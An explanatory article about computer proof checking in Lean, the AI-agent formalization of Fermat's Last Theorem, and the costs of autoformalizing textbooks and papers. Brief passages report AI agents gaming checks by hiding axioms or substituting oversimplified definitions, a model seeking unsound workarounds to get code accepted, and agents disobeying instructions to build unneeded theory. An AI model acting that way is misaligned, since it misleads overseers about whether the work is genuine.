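# Checking AI output with machine-checked proofs after Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

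## What does it mean for a computer to check a proof?

Computer proof checking tests whether a mathematical proof is correct without relying on a human reader. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, with rules as strict as those of a programming language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows logically from earlier ones. The technique is decades old, but few mathematicians used it because writing a proof in such detail took far more work than asking a colleague to read it. AI has made the writing much faster. In August 2026, a team of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on Anthropic's model Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in eleven days.

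The same kind of check works for software, where the theorem is that a program does what its designers require. AI systems now produce mathematics and code faster than people can read them, so it matters how much of the reviewing a proof checker could take over.

### The strain on human reviewers

Careful reading is slow even under the best conditions. Fermat's Last Theorem says that when n is a whole number above 2, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in which a, b and c are all positive whole numbers. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in three days of lectures in June 1993, after some 350 years of failed attempts. According to Anthropic's post on the Claude run, several mathematicians then began checking the argument, and two months later a question from one of them revealed a serious gap. The repair took another year. Wiles worked on it alone at first, then with Richard Taylor, a former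 student, and was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. The proof he published in May 1995 was 129 pages long.

Most papers never get readers that determined, so errors stay in. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on the blog Proofs and Prompts, sorts 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026 by whether a counterexample to something in them turned up. About 6% had a central claim that needed reworking, and another 30% had an error that was simple to fix. Among 137 preprints from August and September 2026, the shares were 1.5% and 16%. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting, which may explain some of the drop, though the second sample is small.

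AI also adds to the amount of mathematics that needs checking. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this industrial pollution, because the human attention needed to separate good mathematics from bad is limited. They had already objected to machine proof in 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and absorbing it into their own work, and that a formal derivation alone does none of this. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, is less hostile to the AI-written work but doubts that the existing publication system can handle it, and proposes a public site where mathematicians would examine and validate AI-produced results.

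Software has the same problem. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to an Anthropic study of how people use its coding tool.

A proof checker addresses the worry about attention better than the worry about understanding. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that journals judge both whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. A proof checker can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but people must still decide whether a result is interesting. Still, checking correctness takes up most of the reading time, and mathematicians already rely on trust for it more than outsiders may suppose. No researcher can verify every result their work depends on, so they rely on authors they know and journals they respect. A manuscript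 from an AI model has no such reputation behind it.

### Formal proofs and proof assistants

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary published proof, by contrast, skips steps its readers will find obvious and cites older papers for others. In principle a person could check a formal proof by hand, but it has too many steps for that to be practical. Mathematicians instead write the proof in a formal language using software called a proof assistant, which checks every step.

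Proof assistants include Isabelle, Rocq, Mizar and Lean. Lean, the most popular with mathematicians, is also a programming language. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human reviewers have approved. Mathlib now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code by more than 700 contributors. Anyone proving something new in Lean can cite a Mathlib theorem instead of proving it again.

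Formalization means rewriting mathematics in a language that a proof assistant can check. Before AI, this took a great deal of work. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture and then led the formalization of his proof. The conjecture states that no packing of equal spheres in three dimensions is denser than the way a grocer stacks oranges. The formalization took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines, or roughly 25,000 lines per person per year. Autoformalization is formalization by AI, which takes in a paper and outputs a formal proof. Hales says it became a practical tool in 2026.

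The introduction to the official Lean tutorial distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using it to verify one. A program that searches for proofs can be erratic and full of bugs and still be useful, as long as a second program that only verifies proofs catches its mistakes.

### A small theorem in Lean

The same Lean tutorial has a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. With different letters for the variables, it runs:

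```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨i, hi⟩, ⟨j, hj⟩ =>
    ⟨i + j, by rw [hi, hj, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines even numbers. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and ∃ means "there exists", so a number n is even if there is some k with n = 2 × k.

The next two lines, up to `:=`, are the formal statement of the theorem. Its hypotheses are that m is even (`hm`) and that n is even (`hn`). The conclusion, after the colon, is that m + n is even. Strictly, the formal statement also includes the definitions it uses, here `IsEven` and Lean's own definitions of the natural numbers, addition and multiplication.

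Everything after `:=` is the proof. Since m is even, there is a number i with m = 2 × i, and `hi` is the name for that fact. Likewise, n = 2 × j for some number j. The proof shows that m + n is even by giving a number whose double is m + n, namely i + j. The last part, beginning with `by`, shows that m + n equals 2 × (i + j). It replaces m and n with 2 × i and 2 × j, then uses the library fact that multiplication distributes over addition (`Nat.mul_add`).

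The tutorial also gives a longer proof of this theorem, with the algebra set out line by line. Once Lean has accepted either proof, later work can use the theorem without anyone needing to know which proof it was. But replacing one definition with another changes what the theorem is about.

### Proofs as objects with types

Lean checks this using types, which many programming languages also use to catch errors, for instance by refusing to multiply a word by a number. Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3 has type `Nat`, and a list of words has type `List String`. A statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. *Functional Programming in Lean*, an introductory book, gives a simple example. The statement 1 + 1 = 2 is a type, and an object called `rfl` (for "reflexivity", the principle that everything equals itself) belongs to it, because both sides compute to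 the same number. The statement 1 + 1 = 15 is also a type, but nothing belongs to it, and Lean rejects `rfl` there with the error "type mismatch". A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so `even_plus_even` is a function that takes proofs that m and n are even and returns a proof that m + n is even. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an object has the right type, which a computer can do mechanically. The lecture notes *A general introduction to type theory* credit the idea to Church, Curry, Howard and de Bruijn.

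People seldom build these objects by hand. They write tactics, small programs such as `rw` in the example, which construct the objects. Lean then passes the finished object to its kernel, the small part of the system that determines whether a proof is valid. The main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). A buggy tactic may construct a defective object, but that object has the wrong type, so the kernel rejects it.

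The method suits AI because the kernel examines only the proof object. It makes no difference whether a Fields medalist, a student or a language model produced it, or how many failed attempts came first. Freer and Subramanian compare the arrangement to cryptography, where an untrusted party supplies a certificate and a simple procedure tests it. Anthropic recounts that people submitted 621 incorrect proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year after a large prize was announced in 1908. The only way to find the mistake in each was to read it. If the rules had required proofs in something like Lean, a computer could have rejected all 621 without anyone reading them.

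Lean's developers still advise caution. Their reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may be written to trick the user or exploit a bug, and recommends stronger checks for both than for a colleague's honest work. Freer and Subramanian doubt that a language model has to intend any deceit, but a model that is trying to get its code accepted will find workarounds, whether or not they are sound. Checking a proof doesn't require trusting its author, but it does require trusting the kernel and the software around it, which can have faults.

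### Axioms and placeholders

A chain of proofs has to start somewhere, and it starts from Lean's built-in rules together with axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three of them:

- **Propositional extensionality.** If two statements each imply the other, they count as equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- **Quotient soundness.** Mathematicians often build new objects by treating different things as the same. They can construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers, for instance, reading (5, 3) as 5 − 3 and (2, 0) as 2 − 0, so that both pairs stand for the integer 2. This axiom makes the two equal in the new system.
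- **Choice.** If a type has at least one member, Lean may pick one without specifying which. This permits proofs that something exists without an example of it.

Proofs can be translated in both directions between standard set theory and the type theory behind Lean. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on how to do this. Translating from type theory into set theory requires some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

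Users can add their own axioms, and Lean cannot check that they are true. A single false axiom can be used to prove any statement. In a two-line example, the Lean manual declares a false statement as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. It lets an author use a lemma now and prove it later, but it is also an obvious way to cheat, because it uses an axiom that can prove anything. A theorem can show Lean's blue check marks in the editor even when something it depends on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. For a finished proof, it should list none beyond the standard three.

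### What a person still has to read

Suppose someone changes the 2 in the definition of `IsEven` to a 3. The proof above works unchanged, because multiplication by 3 distributes over addition just as multiplication by 2 does. Lean still accepts `even_plus_even`, although the theorem is now about multiples of three.

The kernel cannot catch this error because every step of the proof is valid. The problem is faithfulness, which is whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original claim. Judging that requires someone who knows what the author meant, and in real mathematics the mistakes are harder to spot than a 3 in place of a 2.

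Before trusting a checked result, such a person still has to read certain statements and definitions, which are called the audit surface. For the even numbers, these are the definition and the theorem's opening lines, but not the proof. The proof can be far longer than the statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote a single line of Lean in the Fermat run, the statement of the goal, and that the finished proof came to about 13 million lines. That one line involves nothing more advanced than whole numbers, addition and powers. Some of the 29,511 theorems in the proof could have misleading names or descriptions, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would still hold, since the kernel uses only what each theorem actually proves. But anyone who wants to reuse one of those theorems elsewhere has to read its statement first.

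Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to state. Much of modern mathematics concerns objects that take pages to define, and Freer and Subramanian observe that ambitious projects routinely have to build missing parts of the library before they can state their target theorem. Each definition that the statement needs adds to what people must check, and a definition newly written by an AI system has not been through Mathlib's human review.

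## How did Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line of Lean to state, but its proof takes thousands of pages of number theory, and Mathlib contained only a small part of them. Before August 2026, mathematicians expected formalizing the proof to take years.

### The plan before Claude

Jan Bergstra, a Dutch computer scientist, proposed formalizing Wiles's proof about a decade after it appeared. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, began a community project to formalize part of it in Lean. His slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* explain why he did not aim for the whole proof. Until then, a typical formalization project covered at most a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematics, and several authors shared the work. The papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles total only about 150 pages, but they rely on a long list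 of earlier papers. Buzzard therefore set out to derive Fermat's Last Theorem from results known in the 1980s, which he would assume without proof.

The project's plan, *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, lists some of the results it assumes, including a theorem of Barry Mazur's that Claude later had to prove in part. The target date for this first phase is 2029. The EPSRC, a British research council, is paying £1 million over five years. The project follows a more modern route than Wiles took, and Richard Taylor planned nearly all of it, according to the project's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *Fermat's Last Theorem*.

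Claude finished first, using the older proof. Buzzard says in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the result goes much further than he had promised his funder, because it assumes no results from the 1980s without proof. He still has to keep two other promises, which are to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document. He thinks the run adds essentially nothing to mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, but he is excited that AI could formalize so much in eleven days.

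### The mathematical route

Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive integers a, b and c and a prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve called the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), and the rest of the proof shows that no such curve can exist. Certain points on the curve have symmetries that can be studied one prime at a time, and Mazur's theorem shows that at the prime p these symmetries do not split into simpler pieces. Next, the proof shows that the curve is modular, which means that counts of its solutions modulo each prime match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem gives a partial match, correct up to multiples of 3, and Wiles's modularity lifting argument extends it to a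 full match. Where the prime 3 fails, Wiles uses 5 instead. Given both results, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet's produces a much simpler modular form that still matches the curve up to multiples of p. No modular form that simple exists, so the assumed solution cannot exist either.

The agents often proved only as much of these theorems as the argument needs. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it, and found that some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves. Xena notes that the part based on Mazur's work covers only primes p ≥ 17. That is enough because an earlier Lean project had proved Fermat's Last Theorem for the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

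### Why the first attempts failed

Tianyi Peng works at Anthropic and has a research group at Columbia University that makes autoformalization tools. He wanted to see how far Claude could get in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. According to DAPLab, the Columbia lab where Peng and his colleague Shuze Chen work, the agents also duplicated one another's work.

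About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate, came from that work. That is roughly 700,000 lines, more than the whole formalization of the Kepler conjecture. The eleven days don't include these attempts, because the run that began on 7 August used a new platform, Prove2Me, from the start.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why many agents have trouble sharing one large proof. The obvious method is to write out the proof with a `sorry` in every gap and ask agents to fill the gaps. But whenever an agent changes a lemma, the computer has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files interfere with one another's work. Some projects have each agent submit its changes for a maintainer or a lead agent to merge, but then the merging limits how fast the project can go.

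### One card for each theorem

Prove2Me keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof. Each theorem has a card with a description in ordinary language, a list of the libraries and definitions that the statement uses, and the formal statement, with `sorry` where the proof would go. To prove the theorem, an agent submits a separate file. The platform accepts the file if it proves exactly the statement on the card, with no `sorry` and no new axioms. An agent that thinks the statement is false can submit a proof of its negation instead.

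For harder theorems, an agent can submit a proof-sketch, which is a proof that imports other cards, including "open" ones that nobody has proved yet. The sketch fully proves that the theorem follows from the statements it imports, and each open statement becomes a task that any agent can take on.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The version on the platform is about the n-dimensional hypercube, which has 2ⁿ corners. In any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half, at least one corner has √n or more neighbours in the set. For an ordinary cube, n is 3, so any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbours among the other four.

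Huang's proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, to record which corners are neighbours. It works with the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much the matrix stretches space in particular directions. The sketch imports three main lemmas:

1. A certain matrix for the hypercube, Aₙ, has 2ⁿ eigenvalues. Half of them equal √n and the other half equal −√n.
2. Take a symmetric matrix with N rows and keep only m of the rows and the matching columns. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least as large as the (N − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original. (This is one case of Cauchy's interlace theorem.)
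3. Take a graph and a symmetric matrix whose entries are all 0, 1 or −1, with 0 wherever two corners are not neighbours. Some corner has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

Here N is 2ⁿ and m is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so N − m + 1 is 2ⁿ⁻¹. By the second lemma, the part of Aₙ for the chosen corners has an eigenvalue at least as large as the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ. By the first lemma, the top half of the eigenvalues of Aₙ all equal √n, so the part for the chosen corners has an eigenvalue of at least √n. The third lemma then gives a chosen corner with at least √n chosen neighbours. A small fourth lemma shows that an entry of Aₙ is nonzero exactly when its two corners are neighbours.

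Lean can check this argument before anyone has proved any of the four lemmas. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function, so the sketch amounts to a function with four missing inputs. Once agents have proved the four lemmas, the theorem has a complete proof, and the platform automatically marks it as proved. The lemmas can have sketches of their own, so the cards form a dependency graph, with the goal at the top and open statements, or "leaves", at the bottom. An agent working on a leaf never has to download or compile anything above it.

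All this depends on the statements staying fixed. If someone could edit the second lemma after the platform had accepted the sketch, an agent might later prove a weaker lemma, and the theorem above it would wrongly count as proved. So nobody can change a statement or a sketch after submitting it. To correct a mistake, an agent posts a new card. In the Sensitivity project, for example, one agent's sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof. The graph also can't contain loops, or two theorems could each count as proved because of the other.

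On the public platform, a person has to approve each project's main statements, but in the Fermat run, agents wrote every statement below the goal. Anthropic gives three reasons why Prove2Me helped the agents. They could use the graph to see what to try next, even as their own memory of the project degraded. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files made compiling faster. Agents could also search the descriptions for theorems to reuse, although they missed many chances. For example, one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

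The design affected how the finished code is divided into files. Ullrich (2026), one of the creators of the current version of Lean, counted 60,475 files with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. Two files for each of the 29,511 theorems would account for 59,022 of the files.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic launched the run in the early hours of 7 August. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, using an internal research model that the company describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Its published timeline gives these milestones:

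| Day | What the agents finished |
|---|---|
| 1 (7 August) | The existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, which modularity lifting uses |
| 2 | One case of Mazur's theorem, for points of order 19; Wiles's switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5 |
| 5 | The part of Mazur's work that the Frey curve needs |
| 8 | The central step of Ribet's theorem |
| 9 | All 16 steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which connects modular forms to elliptic curves, except for one result underneath them |
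| 11 (17 August) | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, at 11:05 a.m.; modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, at 10:00 p.m. |

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by day 2, more than 10,000 by day 6 and about 30,300 by the end. The final theorem uses 29,511 of them. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The agents wrote about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 460 for each line of the finished proof. A line of Lean contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages and failed attempts.

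Agents had finished pieces of Ribet's theorem and of modularity lifting days earlier, but on the last evening both still depended on a statement that had not been proved. An agent proved the last such statement at 10:00 p.m. Within seconds, the platform had marked every theorem that depended on it as proved, including these two and Fermat's Last Theorem. Several agents then queried the platform to make sure, and one of them called it a "historic moment (modulo re-check)".

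At 10:25 p.m. someone on the team asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was formalized. An agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had checked each proof only against its own card and the cards it imported, and nobody had yet compiled the whole proof. The team began that check the next morning.

### How the agents reviewed one another

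A false intermediate statement cannot make the final theorem wrong, because Lean will not accept a proof of it. But agents may spend hours trying to prove it, and any sketch that imports it needs replacing. So before an agent started on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written.

Anthropic says this review caught several false statements early. At 10:10 a.m. on day 9, an agent found a false statement. By 12:54 p.m., agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it. One card in that branch was labeled "P2 v6", which suggests that they had already rewritten it several times. Review also saved work on day 10, when a reviewer pointed out that a statement an agent had expected to be fairly hard followed in a few lines from two lemmas already on the platform.

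Reviewers made mistakes too. On the morning of day 11, a reviewing agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. It had argued that one case held without computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the final theorem was proved, an agent objected to a second lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning and found that it had wrongly assumed that if two maps agree after multiplying by r, they must have agreed before. On a clock, for example, doubling one o'clock and doubling seven o'clock both give two o'clock. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had made the same kind of mistake in its own work and caught it before going further.

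These cases suggest that computing an example is a better check than arguing that a statement ought to hold, as it would be for human referees. They don't show how reliable the reviews were overall, because Anthropic doesn't say how many false statements reviewers caught or missed, and Claude itself chose most of the excerpts in the timeline. Even if every reviewer had approved a false statement, the kernel would have rejected any proof of it, so the statement would have stayed open until someone disproved it or found a way around it.

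### Estimates and outcomes

The agents also estimated how long each step would take, and they often guessed far too high. On day 10, one agent handed another a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part with the estimate "weeks". The second agent wrote a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try after two hours and 16 minutes. The agent said it was quick mainly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

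Mazur's theorem was similar. On the morning of day 5, the agents' shared plan allowed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of the argument. At about 3:30 p.m. they cut this to between a few days and a week, and they finished at about 9:40 p.m.

The agents' estimates of how long steps would take were sometimes wrong. On day 4, an agent checked a lemma that another agent had estimated would take a few days, and found that proving it as stated required Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. A week later, the agents proved the version of Ribet's theorem they needed. They may have been estimating how long a human expert would take, which would explain the size of the error, but Anthropic doesn't say. The timeline is also a selection of memorable moments and doesn't compare every estimate with its outcome.

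### What people contributed

According to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean except the one-line goal. They gave encouragement and occasionally commented on priorities. Two of Peng's instructions are public: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". (A Jacobian is a geometric object associated with a curve.) Neither instruction includes guidance on how to prove anything, but recognizing that the Jacobian should be a priority takes some knowledge of number theory.

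The agents also built on much earlier human work. Wiles and others had found the proof, and Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had written it up. Mathlib supplied the groundwork. The opening steps follow the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and the earlier work on regular primes. People also designed Prove2Me, and the attempts without that platform failed. DAPLab takes this as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model.

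A later experiment complicates that conclusion. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They coordinated through a shared database and ordinary tools for managing code. They took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the August run, and their proof was a seventh as long. But these agents ran on an early version of a newer model, and Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were intermediate milestones. It also gave them the definitions those statements used and 47 lemmas with finished proofs from the August run. The August agents had to work out the intermediate statements themselves.

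## What does autoformalization cost on other mathematics?

Most people who want mathematics checked have neither an AI company's computers nor the head start that the 1,000 agents had in the Fermat rerun. In a test closer to their situation, Anthropic's researchers also used three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together through Prove2Me and finished in three days. The subscriptions cost roughly $200 a month each, or about $600 in total even counting the whole month.

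### Textbooks

Vinogradov's theorem has a far shorter proof than Fermat's. The best cost records for larger jobs come from textbooks. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran about 30,000 Claude agents for a week on a graduate algebraic combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages. The agents formalized all 340 of the definitions and theorems the researchers had targeted, in about 130,000 lines of Lean. The researchers estimate the cost at $100,000, or roughly $200 a page, and think a team of human experts would have cost about as much or more.

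Most of that money paid for input tokens. The model processes an agent's whole conversation again at every step, so the agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote only 561 million. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but the logs did not record how often this discount applied, so $100,000 is an estimate. The output tokens cost $14,000 with or without the discount, but the total bill would have been $430,000 without it.

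The agents also wasted a lot of work. About half of the input tokens went to agents that never resumed after a restart. Others tried to prove results that the book only mentions. For example, agents disobeyed their instructions and began building the theory behind Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to tile a board with dominoes. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that fixing such problems could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten with the same model.

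Several of the same researchers then built a more organized system, AutoformBot, and ran it on 26 open-access textbooks (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*). One agent splits a book into tasks and records which tasks depend on others. Worker agents carry out the tasks, and reviewers check the results. When a task fails, another agent writes down what went wrong for the next worker to read. Each book took about a week. The resulting library, ATLAS, has more than 45,000 Lean declarations (definitions and theorems) and about 484,000 lines.

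The agents formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71%) but did not complete any of the books. The share ranged from 99% for real analysis, at about 3 million tokens per finished statement, to 40% for Lie groups, at more than 600 million. Mathlib already covers real analysis well, but the hardest statements often need theory that neither Mathlib nor the book develops. The researchers stopped work on a book once each new success needed exponentially more computing, so the remaining 29% would probably take much more computing than the first 71%.

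The 71% includes targets whose own proofs are complete but rely on other targets whose proofs are not. AI judges graded the statements, because some workers had hidden axioms deep in the code or replaced a difficult object with an oversimplified definition. Human experts inspected one book and agreed with the judges. Other textbook projects have checked less. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 479 pages on real and convex analysis into 153,853 lines of code in about three weeks. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes the quality checks on that project and on the combinatorics textbook as limited and subjective.

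Gaps in Mathlib affect the cost of every later project. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that Lean needs the contents of 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks before people can even state most modern research theorems in it. At $100,000 a book, formalizing them would cost $100 million to $1 billion. The Fermat run fills fewer of these gaps than you might expect from its size, because agents proved many of its theorems only for the special cases they needed.

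### Subscriptions and API prices

Chen and colleagues report much lower costs for four projects, called missions, that people completed on Prove2Me in June and July 2026. The table compares them with the combinatorics textbook and the Fermat run.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics (textbook) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | about $100,000 at API prices |
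| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 in subscriptions |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 in subscriptions |
| Exact matrix completion (research paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 in subscriptions |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (complexity theory) | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 in subscriptions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | dozens | 11 | no published figure |

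The costs of the missions and the combinatorics textbook are not directly comparable, though the missions look hundreds of times cheaper. The textbook's $100,000 is the cost of every token at the rate developers pay to use a model from their own programs, through an API. For the missions, Chen and colleagues multiplied $200 a month by the number of people who took part, regardless of how many tokens their agents used.

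Two other projects reported both subscription and API prices. Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, paid $200 for a subscription and calculated that the same tokens would have cost about $6,300 through the API, or 32 times as much. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, paid about $1,200 for subscriptions over six months, for work that would have cost $13,681 through the API, or 11 times as much. At those ratios, the $400 spent on *Bandit Algorithms* would correspond to roughly $5,000 to $13,000 through the API. That is still far below $100,000 for a similar number of lines, though the *Bandit Algorithms* contributors may have used more or less of their allowance than Ilin did.

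Subscription prices also leave out people's time. Ilin estimates about 50 hours of active supervision over ten days, which would cost more than the subscription at any professional wage. The agent counts aren't comparable either. Most of the 30,000 agents in the combinatorics run were short-lived, and only about 3,500 finished with work that went into the shared code.

### Better models or better platforms

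Better models or a better platform may explain some of the remaining gap, but the table can't separate their effects. The combinatorics agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had to queue to merge their changes. The Prove2Me agents had newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a platform that let them work on separate theorems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two effects would take an experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the platform.

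Rammal and colleagues ran small experiments of this type on AutoformBot, using a combinatorics book with 39 targets. With everything else the same and a budget of 1.2 billion tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%. They then kept Claude and removed parts of the system. With 600 million tokens, the full system completed 77%. That fell to 64% without the agent that revises the plan, 57% without the one that records lessons from failures, and 51% without the one that grades finished targets. So both the model and the system around it made a large difference on this book. We can't tell from these experiments how much each contributed to the low cost of the Prove2Me missions.

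### Lines and tokens in the Fermat run

The Fermat agents wrote about 1.2 million lines a day, or about 950,000 without generated boilerplate. They wrote about as many lines every half hour as one person wrote in a year on the Kepler conjecture. They used about six billion output tokens for 29,511 theorems, or roughly 203,000 per theorem.

These ratios don't measure how much mathematics the agents did. The rerun's proof was far shorter, so a high line count can just mean a long-winded proof. The number of theorems depends on how the agents divided up the work. Counting the 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files as well lowers the figure to about 11,000 tokens per result. The figure for the combinatorics textbook also depends on what is counted, with 1.65 million output tokens per target but 95,000 per declaration. The averages also count a routine lemma the same as a step in Ribet's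 theorem.

The price of the August run can't be calculated from its six billion output tokens alone, because that count leaves out input. At about $25 per million output tokens, the rate behind the combinatorics estimate, the output would cost $150,000. If output made up the same share of the total cost as it did there, the whole run would have cost around $1 million. That is only a guess, since Anthropic used an internal model with no public price and the eleven days exclude the failed early attempts. But it suggests that the August run was expensive, even if smaller jobs are becoming routine.

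### Whole research papers

A mathematician with a new paper needs a formalization of that paper, including whatever definitions Mathlib lacks. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, built a system that starts from a PDF:

1. One agent extracts the definitions, assumptions and theorems, and records which depend on which.
2. For each item, a second agent writes a Lean statement and a third compares it with the paper. If they differ, another agent repairs the statement and the comparison starts again.
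3. The system freezes the statements, and agents prove them in order of dependency. One agent plans a proof and another writes it, reporting back whenever it gets stuck.
4. The system compiles the whole paper as a single project.

Autoformalizing 20 papers about optimization took between 11 million and 275 million tokens per paper, with little connection to length. A 43-page paper took 80 million tokens and a 17-page one took 193 million. All 20 projects compiled with no `sorry`, and experts judged 473 of the 494 items faithful to the papers. One of the failures was a theorem that assumed the property it was supposed to prove.

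These papers come from one narrow area, and the researchers had already formalized part of a standard textbook as a shared library for them. Other fields would need their own libraries first. Token use also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Terra to prove the same 81 items, which were all the items in three of the papers.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues built a different system, Theo, which concentrates on missing definitions. When a paper uses a concept that Mathlib lacks, agents write a definition, state some well-known facts that should follow from it, and try to prove them. If they can't, the definition is probably wrong or awkward, so they write another. Theo's proofs start from the main theorem and leave the lemmas for later, like the proof-sketches on Prove2Me, so the agents don't spend days on a lemma that turns out to be too weak.

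Theo can also accept results from earlier papers as axioms, much as a referee relies on cited work without checking it again. The researchers formalized the main theorems of seven papers, five from a leading conference in theoretical computer science and two by OpenAI. Two needed no extra axioms, and the others needed one to three. Each formalization cost between $438 and $4,527 at API prices. All seven succeeded, but the researchers chose the papers and left out the algorithms in some of them, so this result doesn't show the success rate for research papers in general.

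### Proofs that might be wrong

When agents get stuck on a long-established proof, the proof is seldom at fault. In the combinatorics run, agents wrote two definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, an operation that rearranges numbers in a grid, and got both wrong. Some of the book's lemmas were false under these definitions, and agents found counterexamples but didn't trace them to the definitions. With a new proof, such counterexamples could also mean that the author had made a mistake.

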